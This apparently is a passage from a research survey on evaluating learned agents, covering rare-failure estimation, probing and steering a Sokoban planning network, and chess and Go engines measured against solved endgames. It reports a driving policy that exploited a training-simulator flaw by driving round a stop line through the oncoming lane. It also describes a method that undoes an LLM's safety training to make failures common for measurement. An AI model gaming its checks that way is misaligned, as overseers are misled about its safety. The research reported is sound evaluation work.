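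$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(X_t)}{Q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

If the test uses a start ten times too often, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any Q, as long as every start from which the agent can fail has some chance of being selected.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of starts are hard, and the agent fails once in 100 runs from those and once in a million from the rest. The true failure rate is then about 1.01 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure. Now suppose half of the 10,000 test runs use hard starts. They produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, for a weighted total of about 1, as in ordinary sampling. The easy half will almost certainly produce no failures, but any that occurs has a weight of 1.98. The standard error is about 20 per cent of the true rate, compared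 with 100 per cent for ordinary sampling, which would need about 25 times as many runs to be as precise.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the best Q is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where f is the true failure probability. The program can sample from this distribution by drawing a start at random and keeping it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. It discards the other starts without running the agent. In the example, the square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, which gives almost exactly the half-and-half split.

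They then measured how many runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95 per cent of evaluations. Driving took 750 runs instead of 11,000, and the humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every important way of failing. The researchers knew the true rates only because they also ran the agents 5 million and 20 million times by the ordinary method, so someone using the faster method to reduce the number of runs won't be able to check its estimates this way.

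Knowing the failure rates also helps choose which version of an agent to use. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. Ordinary testing had found no failures in 36 versions by the end, so it could not rank those 36. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing chose. Reliability had not improved steadily during training, so the latest version was not necessarily the safest. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same difficulty in training self-driving cars, where dangerous events are so rare that a program has few examples to learn from.

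### Failures the predictor misses

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to those of its weaker versions. Suppose another 1 per cent of starts in the example are just as hard, but the predictor rates them as easy because no earlier version failed there. The true rate is now about 2 in 10,000. Only about 50 of the 10,000 test runs will use the overlooked starts, and about 60 per cent of the time none of these runs will fail. The estimate is then half the true rate, with no sign of an error. Otherwise it is too high, because each of these failures has a weight of 1.98. The estimates are still right on average, but most are too low.

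Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, and their humanoid predictor also assigns higher risk to poses unlike those in its training data. They suggest also running the ordinary method and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation, but it won't help when the overlooked failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

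Choosing starts also doesn't reduce the simulation needed if failures depend mainly on chance events later in the run. Language models are an extreme case, since each word or word fragment is chosen partly at random, and a failure may depend on a long series of such choices. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore change the model instead of the start. They train a copy that produces the failure more often, sample from it, and weight each output by its probability under the original model. In their most easily checked tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. The method could still miss some kinds of failure, a danger they call "under-coverage".

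Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a hypothetical weaker version of the model. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then shift them in the opposite direction from that training until failures become common. In one task, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison took. At the setting they chose, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. They used these failures to calculate how fast the failure rate was changing, then extended that trend back to estimate the real model's rate.

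Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Each estimate needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. When failures took several forms, weighting was sometimes far off and extending the trend worked better. But extending the trend assumes that it continues through a range where nobody has measured it, and Reichherzer and colleagues say that the good result in their main example was partly luck.

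### Choosing runs for people to watch

A person can watch only a few rollouts, so the choice of rollouts matters. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for ten starting states whose rollouts together reveal as much as possible about a policy. Their program, REACT, encodes each starting state as a string of bits. In each of 40 rounds, it runs the agent from ten starting states, makes new ones by flipping bits or combining two strings, and keeps the ten best.

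A rollout scores well if its path lies far from those of the other rollouts. It also scores well if it differs from them in how much of the space it covers or in how certain the agent is, measured by the average probability it gave to the actions it took. Computing these scores doesn't require knowing the right action.

To judge the results, Altmann and colleagues used a measure they call fidelity, which is roughly how widely the rollouts' rewards spread around their average. Ten identical rollouts score zero. They compared REACT with random starts and with a search that tried to maximise fidelity directly:

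| Policy | REACT | Random starts | Search for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT did best on the grids and the least trained arm, but random starts beat it on the other two arms. The low scores in the last row may not be a fault, because the fully trained arm behaved much the same wherever it started. The measure captures only how much outcomes vary, and Altmann and colleagues did not test whether people who watched the rollouts understood the policy better.

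The grid with holes gives the best reason to vary the starting position. The agent took an optimal path to the goal from the one position used in training but often did worse from others, so a test from the training position alone would have made its play look perfect. But the open grid has only 81 possible starting cells, and running the agent from all of them would probably take fewer rollouts than the search.

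### What explanations cost

Explaining a single decision can also require many calculations. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues needs a separate network pass for each patch it blurs. On a DQN's screen of 84 × 84 pixels, blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction takes 17 × 17 = 289 passes. Explaining every step of a half-hour game of 27,000 steps would take about 7.8 million passes. That is still feasible because the game doesn't have to run again.

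Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among features, can require far more computation. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0 when given neither the ball's position nor the paddle's, 4 when given only the ball's, 2 when given only the paddle's, and 10 when given both. The ball's position adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The paddle's is 4. With $m$ features there are $2^m$ combinations to evaluate, which is 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty.

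The computation needed for each evaluation depends on what one wants to explain. Explaining an action or a value estimate takes repeated passes through the network. Explaining the outcome is harder because each combination of features requires its own expected return, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out. If each return took 320 rollouts, as for the coin-tossing agent, explaining one state with ten features, which form 1,024 combinations, would require about 328,000 rollouts.

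*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one shortcut, which is to train networks to predict the Shapley values. Training took more computation as the number of states grew, but hardly any more as the number of features grew. However, the researchers could check the networks' accuracy only on small problems where they could compute the exact values.

### Faster simulators and more expensive agents

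Simulating robots has become much faster since 2018. The reference failure rates for Uesato and colleagues' 50 humanoid versions took 8 million runs and 231 days of processor time. Newer simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such simulator, Isaac Gym, simulates a robot hand at 150,000 steps per second on a single GPU. At that speed, 8 million runs of 1,000 steps would take about 15 hours. This comparison is rough because a hand is not a humanoid and published speeds are hard to compare. Some include learning time, and 19 of the 47 papers in the review that name such a simulator don't report how many copies they ran.

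*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator that trains on 42 years of simulated driving per hour using eight GPUs. Its policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. If the policy were simulated at the training speed, an incident would occur about every 25 minutes, and estimating the incident rate with a 10 per cent standard error, which needs 100 incidents, would take less than two days.

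Agents built on large language models have made simulation more expensive. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, including programming, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 300,000 clean runs would cost about $550,000, and the 10 million runs needed for a precise estimate about $18 million. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 for one set of tasks to over $450 for another. They skipped one model on the most expensive set because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000.

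More recent evaluations are not obviously cheaper. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices collected in June 2026 for running three leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. One pass cost between $715 and $935. On a similar set with images, the most expensive model cost $2,270. The paper's own method stops a run once its outcome looks predictable, which saves 13 to 26 per cent of the steps, and its predictions are right 89 to 97 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for ranking agents but not for finding a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, because the wrong predictions would far outnumber the failures.

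### When the simulator cannot be reset, or is wrong

To start an agent in a difficult situation, a researcher needs a simulator that can be set to a chosen state. If the state can't be set directly, the researcher can replay the actions that led to it, provided the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, as the Atari emulator does. Neither is usually possible on a live website or a public road, but researchers can still choose among recorded situations. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a large study of real driving to represent normal traffic and include rare, high-risk situations.

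A failure rate measured in simulation also holds only for that simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a tension between speed and realism in driving simulators. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies in a fast, simplified simulator on a map of the city of Tartu, Estonia. One of them trained on 630 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days on one GPU. In CARLA, a slower and more detailed simulator, the two policies scored 30 and 29 on standard routes where Gigaflow's policy scores 93. Part of the difference may come from the maps, since Gigaflow's policy had trained on CARLA's maps and theirs had not. In earlier trials without random variation in how the cars steered and accelerated, their policies had made almost no progress in CARLA.

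The researchers examined 110 cases in which CARLA recorded one of the policies running a red light. They estimate that about 84 per cent resulted from a difference between the two simulators' rules. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line earlier but were not fully inside the junction when the light changed.

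In the other 16 per cent, the policy exploited a flaw in the training simulator. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car drove around it in the oncoming lane without penalty. That simulator would have recorded these manoeuvres as safe driving no matter how many more times it was run.

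## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read and altered

Recordings of an agent's behaviour can also help check claims about what goes on inside its network. If the network holds a plan and someone has read it correctly, the agent's later moves will match the reading. Several studies have tried this check on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the level is lost, even if the player goes on moving boxes for another 50 steps. A solved level is easy to recognise, but the shortest solution can be very hard to find. On the boards in these studies, which have 64 squares and four boxes, a computer could still find it, because the boxes and the player can form at most about 38 million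 arrangements. The shortest solution shows what the agent should do, but the question here is what it will do and whether it has worked that out in advance.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in planning routine or model of the game's rules. Like the A2C agents in the edited Atari games, it learned only by trial and error. Yet it behaves as if it plans, solving more levels when researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start.

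*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of the agent that solves 97.3 per cent of levels it has not seen before. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

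### The agent's own future as the answer key

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that this network would store its plans square by square, and defined two labels for each square. One gives the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. The other gives the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

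These labels depend on the agent's later moves, which the board doesn't show, so the researchers let the agent finish the level and then read the labels off the recording. Suppose the agent pushes a box right from some square at step 12 and pushes another box up from the same square at step 30. The square's box label is "right" until step 12, then "up" until step 30, and "never" after that.

This makes the agent's own future behavior the ground truth. The trained agent always takes its top-rated move and Sokoban has no randomness, so a single rollout gives exact labels. The labels also don't depend on good play. If the agent is about to make a level unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner, that push is the correct label, and a probe that predicts a better move is wrong. By contrast, probes for chess concepts in the self-taught program AlphaZero need labels from outside the agent.

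Each probe is a simple linear classifier. It takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer stores for a square, computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each label $k$, and picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

About nine squares in ten have the box label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, for example) with recall R (the share of true "up" squares that it finds):

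$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the average F1 scores for the four directions, using the network's second layer:

| What the probe sees | Box pushes | Agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of one square | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| The network's activity for one square | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| The contents of 3 × 3 squares | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| The network's activity for 3 × 3 squares | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the probes that take the board as input, because even the largest patch in the study, 7 × 7 squares, omits part of the board, while the network's activity at one square can depend on all of it. But a weighted sum of 32 numbers cannot compute a route around walls, so the network must have already computed most of the route.

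Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next move, the move after that, and so on. Probes given a whole layer's activity and 64 times as many weights predicted the moves one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes given the whole board. If the network keeps such a list, a linear probe cannot read it.

### How a plan takes shape

The researchers drew the probe's answers as arrows on the board and watched routes grow from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a route from both ends at once. If each end grows by one square per tick, a route of ten squares is complete after five ticks instead of ten. Several routes often grew during the same tick. An ordinary search program extends one position at a time, but this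 network updates every square together, which is why the researchers call its method "parallelized".

Some routes also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, they led it along a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until one route switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found a way round. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the network sometimes took it and sometimes kept to the old route.

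To measure this development, they made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The F1 scores rose over those ticks, meaning that the arrows came closer to what the agent later did. They describe this as the plan improving, but an agent that settled early on a bad plan and carried it out would get a perfect score. The agent also solves more levels after waiting, which is separate evidence that the later plans are better.

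The agent's later behavior also can't show whether the probe correctly read a route that the agent rejected. If the network considers a route at the second tick and drops it at the fourth, the second tick's arrows won't match what the agent later did and will be counted as errors, although the probe may have read them correctly. Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from such rejected routes, in levels the researchers built to make them easy to see.

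Another of their tests uses no probe, so it avoids this problem. They built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor, which blocks the agent from reaching a second box at the far end. If the network searches backward from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. A fixed rule such as "never block a corridor" would not explain why every four extra squares required one more waiting step.

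### Writing a plan into the network

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe's weights for a label point in the direction in which the activity must move for the probe to give that answer. The researchers therefore added the weights to the activity at the chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk or for it to push a box along. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. Each figure covers 200 levels and averages five sets of vectors:

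| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because anything that steers the agent away from one of two routes tends to send it down the other. When the researchers wrote only the direction, without the "never" marks, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. Blocking the short route therefore accounts for much of the near-perfect success on the agent's route.

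A further experiment is more convincing because steering the agent away from a route was not enough for it to succeed. The experiment used 200 blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without waiting. The researchers wrote a single step into the network, the agent's later move into the mouth of the corridor. When they made this change in the second layer, the agent very often pushed the nearby box out of the way first and went on to solve the level.

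In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a DRC they had trained themselves. They tried to redirect a single move in positions from a standard set of difficult levels, making the smallest change to the network's activity that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value. Changing a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, and in 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success with any of them. The agent mostly did not make pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

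The box plan strongly influences what the agent does but does not determine every move. The plan for the agent's own steps seems to matter much less in ordinary play than in levels built around a choice of two paths.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The 2024 study also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. Every step costs 0.1 points, so an observer with Q\* would mark the whole circle as a mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles give the network extra ticks to finish its plan. In medium-difficulty levels, they found 13,702 circles, most of which began in the first five steps, and they tested the idea in several ways.

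They first compared steps in circles with other steps at the same point in a level, this time using hard levels. The plan's F1 score was 51 per cent where circles began and 68 per cent elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. This fits the idea but could also reflect harder positions. When they made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length in the training levels. The circles evidently helped by giving the agent extra time, not through the movement itself.

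Finally, they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. The shift to a less penalized action is unsurprising, but the steady total suggests that the agents had been circling in order to wait all along.

This agent can therefore benefit from a step that makes no progress on the puzzle, because the step gives it time to finish a plan it would otherwise act on too early. A perfect player would not need the extra time. As in the two-state game, where the best action in A depends on what the agent will do in B, the best action here depends on how the agent will act later.

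### The plan in the weights

A probe can combine numbers that drive behaviour with others that only correlate with them, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a channel, so there are 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected them by hand and judged that 59 hold parts of planned routes. Some channels, for example, are active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

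They tested this sorting by erasing what channels remembered from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the second group, reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Changing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent achieved with the box probe. The improvement was much larger for the agent's own moves, from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent.

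The weights between the channels show how the network extends a route. The network computes each square's new activity from that of its neighbours, using small grids of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board. Suppose the "push right" channel is active where a box stands. One kernel passes this activity to the next square on the right, then to the one after that. Another extends the route backward from a target by activating the squares to the target's left. The kernels that pass activity between directions, such as from "push right" to "push down", are weaker, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go straight.

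Walls add negative activity, and the same kernels carry it back along the route until the dead end fades and another route can grow. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains. The researchers tested both mechanisms by altering them. When they made the negative activity positive, the neighbouring part of the route survived in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9 per cent for channels that hold imminent moves. When they cut the connections between the competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

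They also used the kernels to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the activity faded before a route was complete. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed to solve. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the appendix that setting makes the activity on a level of this size chaotic. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is probably not unique to one network.

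The network normally picks the shorter route, and its kernels suggest that this is because short routes are finished sooner, not because it compares lengths. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route, the network chose the shorter one. A network that compared lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times, although this test used only one level.

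The finding also bears on a disagreement about whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value, because they could find no such value in its activity. Bush and colleagues describe the process as search with evaluation. The weights show that the network extends several routes in parallel until the strongest suppresses the rest, but a route's strength is not an estimate of return. Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly one defines "value". The account also does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

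### Planning, or only predictable?

If a probe can read an agent's future path from its network, that does not show that the agent plans. A probe might well do the same for an agent that always follows the wall on its left, which is predictable but does not plan. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes mainly support the claim that information is present in a network, and interventions the claim that the network uses it.

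Even an intervention may not show that an agent plans. If changing the activity for the next move changes that move, the researcher may have found only the activity that controls it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story-writing language models, gives a stricter requirement from earlier work, that a change should affect both the future target and the steps that prepare for it. The blocked-corridor experiment comes close to meeting this requirement. The researchers changed the agent's activity to represent a later step, and the agent first cleared the way for that step. By contrast, making the wall-follower's network represent a different step ten squares ahead would not change what it does now.

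Together with the corridor lengths and the weights, this is strong evidence that the DRC plans in Sokoban. There is weaker evidence that it weighs the consequences of each plan, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires.

### Beyond one small puzzle

The method had unusually favourable conditions. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square's label. The game has few kinds of object, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. Most importantly, the method still required someone to guess which concepts the network might use.

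Bush and colleagues got similar results with DRCs of other sizes and with a network that has no memory between moves, in which plans seemed to develop from layer to layer instead. Memory still appears to help. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban agent with memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best agent without memory, which had eight.

Changing the game caused more trouble, because the labels from Sokoban hardly worked in Mini PacMan, another grid game. After some experimenting, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they suspected that even this only correlated with the real plan. They call these results very preliminary and report no interventions for that game. They also suggest probing a Breakout agent for the bricks it will remove over the next ten hits, then trying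 to make it tunnel elsewhere. This would directly test the tunnel-digging skill that Zahavy and colleagues inferred from their map.

Researchers have since looked for future actions in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a probe on the model GPT-OSS-20B predicted the agent's next action 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best probe got all of the next five actions right only 7.3 per cent of the time, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in general text, probes predicting eight tokens (words or parts of words) ahead did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was, so future output cannot always be read from a network.

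*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) gave teams of AI research agents the Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the published findings. Chung also co-wrote the original study. The teams recovered 8.33 of its 11 findings on average. They did better at finding what probes could read than at changing the agent's behaviour, and they missed the finding that the agent searches from both ends. The language models may have seen the 2025 paper in training, so this isn't a fully independent replication. But other systems built on some of the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so any memory of the paper was not enough by itself. Du and Chung found that those systems had chosen unsuitable concepts to probe for early on, which limited all their later work.

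## Strong players measured against solved games and endgames

An agent's later moves can confirm an interpretation of its plan, but they can't show whether a better plan was available. For a few games and endgames, researchers have worked out the best moves completely. A solver or table that gives these moves, called an oracle, lets us measure how far a superhuman player (one that beats any person) falls short of perfect play (an optimal move in every position).

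When Romein and Bal solved the board game awari in 2002, their solution showed that the two best programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases, as Husna and Müller (2025) recount in *Analysing KataGo*. Experts had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

### Working backwards from the end

In a game for two players, the value of a position depends on what the opponent does, so the theory assumes that both sides play as well as possible. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. Unless the game is over, the value of position s is then

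$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[-V^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.

A computer can solve a chess ending by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known. It lists every position with the given pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the positions still unmarked are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve those first. The resulting table, called an endgame tablebase, gives the correct result for every position in it.

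Tablebases now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, including about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the tables took five months to compute and fill 18.4 terabytes. In one position, the winning side needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture.

An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. At the same compression, the complete eight-piece tables would fill more than 1,600 terabytes, and Lichess' *Op1* describes them as "not on the horizon". Lichess does offer tables for eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path. These positions make up only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those reached in real games. But a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so for most of it researchers have to find errors without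 an oracle.

Even with an oracle, a mistake can be defined in more than one way. If only the result counts, every winning move is equally good, however long the win takes, but if later rewards count for less, only the fastest win is optimal. An oracle's ratings are also based on perfect play by the opponent, so in a lost position it may rate all moves as equally bad, even if one sets a trap that most real opponents would fall into.

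### How AlphaZero-style programs learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting from random play and given only the rules. Its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result on a scale from −1 to 1 (the value).

Before each move, the program looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs several hundred simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the average for every move on the way there. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

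$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability under the policy output, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. Suppose c = 1 and the position has had 100 visits. A move with probability 0.3 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.05, while one with probability 0.1 and only two visits gets 0.33.

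After the search, the visit counts usually indicate the best move more reliably than the policy output did. Training adjusts the policy output to match these counts and the value output to predict the game's result. The improved network then plays new games, and the cycle repeats. The value output therefore learns to predict the results of the program's own games, and these can differ from a position's true value when either side makes a mistake.

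### Leela Chess Zero in small endings

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero for chess, trained on volunteers' computers. Haque, Wei and Müller tested it on nine endings with three or four pieces in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022). They used every winning or drawing position in which a wrong move was possible, and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result.

They compared a strong network with an early version from the same training run, and tried each with and without search. Adding up their counts for the 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these error rates:

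| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong version | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong version made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. More than half were in endings where each side had one pawn. It made none in the three-piece endings.

In one of the mistakes, White had three plausible king moves, two of which won, while the third, to c3, only drew. The network gave the drawing move the highest probability, 32 per cent, and a value of 0.91, when its true value is 0. It gave the winning moves values of 0.85 and 0.39. The search therefore spent most of its simulations on the drawing move and switched to a winning one only after about 12,000. In another position, the policy output gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, but the search chose a drawing move until it had run well over 1,600 simulations.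 A short search can thus lead to a worse choice than the policy output alone if the value output is wrong.

Mistakes were also more common in unusual positions. For each position, Haque and colleagues counted the moves to checkmate after the best move or, in drawn positions, after a losing one. The network on its own made more mistakes at distances that few positions share. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Connect Four, where a solver provided the true values. The agents' value estimates were worse for positions that came up less often in play, even though a conventional search program could solve those positions faster. The network's accuracy seems to depend more on how often the agent has met a position than on how hard the position is to calculate.

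Tablebases may not be an independent test of Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes a tool that looks up positions from training games in endgame tablebases and corrects the recorded results. If the networks in the study learned from corrected games, part of their accuracy came from the same kind of data that the researchers used to test them.

Haque (2021) extended the test to a harder ending, queen and rook against queen. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that, on a random sample of about 831,000 positions, draws were much harder for Leela to play than wins. More search helped again, but Husna and Müller say that some difficult five-piece endings remain far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

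*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish, a chess program that combines a more traditional search with a small, fast network. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of winning positions and 1.67 per cent of drawing ones. Leela's figures were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the endings where the researchers tried it.

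The researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850, so these figures don't show either at its best. In queen against queen, this version of Leela erred in 0.96 per cent of positions without search, compared with 0.15 per cent for the strong version in the earlier study. An error rate measured this way applies only to the version and settings tested.

The tablebases also revealed a strange pattern in the mistakes Stockfish makes without search. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, it rarely spoiled a win, but the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions where it did, compared with 57.5 per cent of the positions it played correctly. A person would normally just take the pawn. The tablebases show that Stockfish's moves were wrong, but the reason for the pattern is unknown.

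### KataGo on solvable Go endgames

Nobody can build tablebases for Go in the same way, because the board fills up during the game instead of emptying. But late in a game, walls of safe stones can divide the board into areas where moves don't affect the other areas. A solver can then analyse each area and combine the results, which is far faster than searching the whole board.

Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They started with 22 published problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play, and adapted them so that the solver could separate the areas. Further positions came from games in which the solver played itself and from simplified versions of one large problem. These are the shares of positions in which KataGo's strong network found a correct move, averaged over five runs:

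| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Adapted problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from the solver's games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. KataGo played White, the winning side, against the solver in 120 games from positions in the third set, winning 109 and losing 11. When the solver played White, it won all 120.

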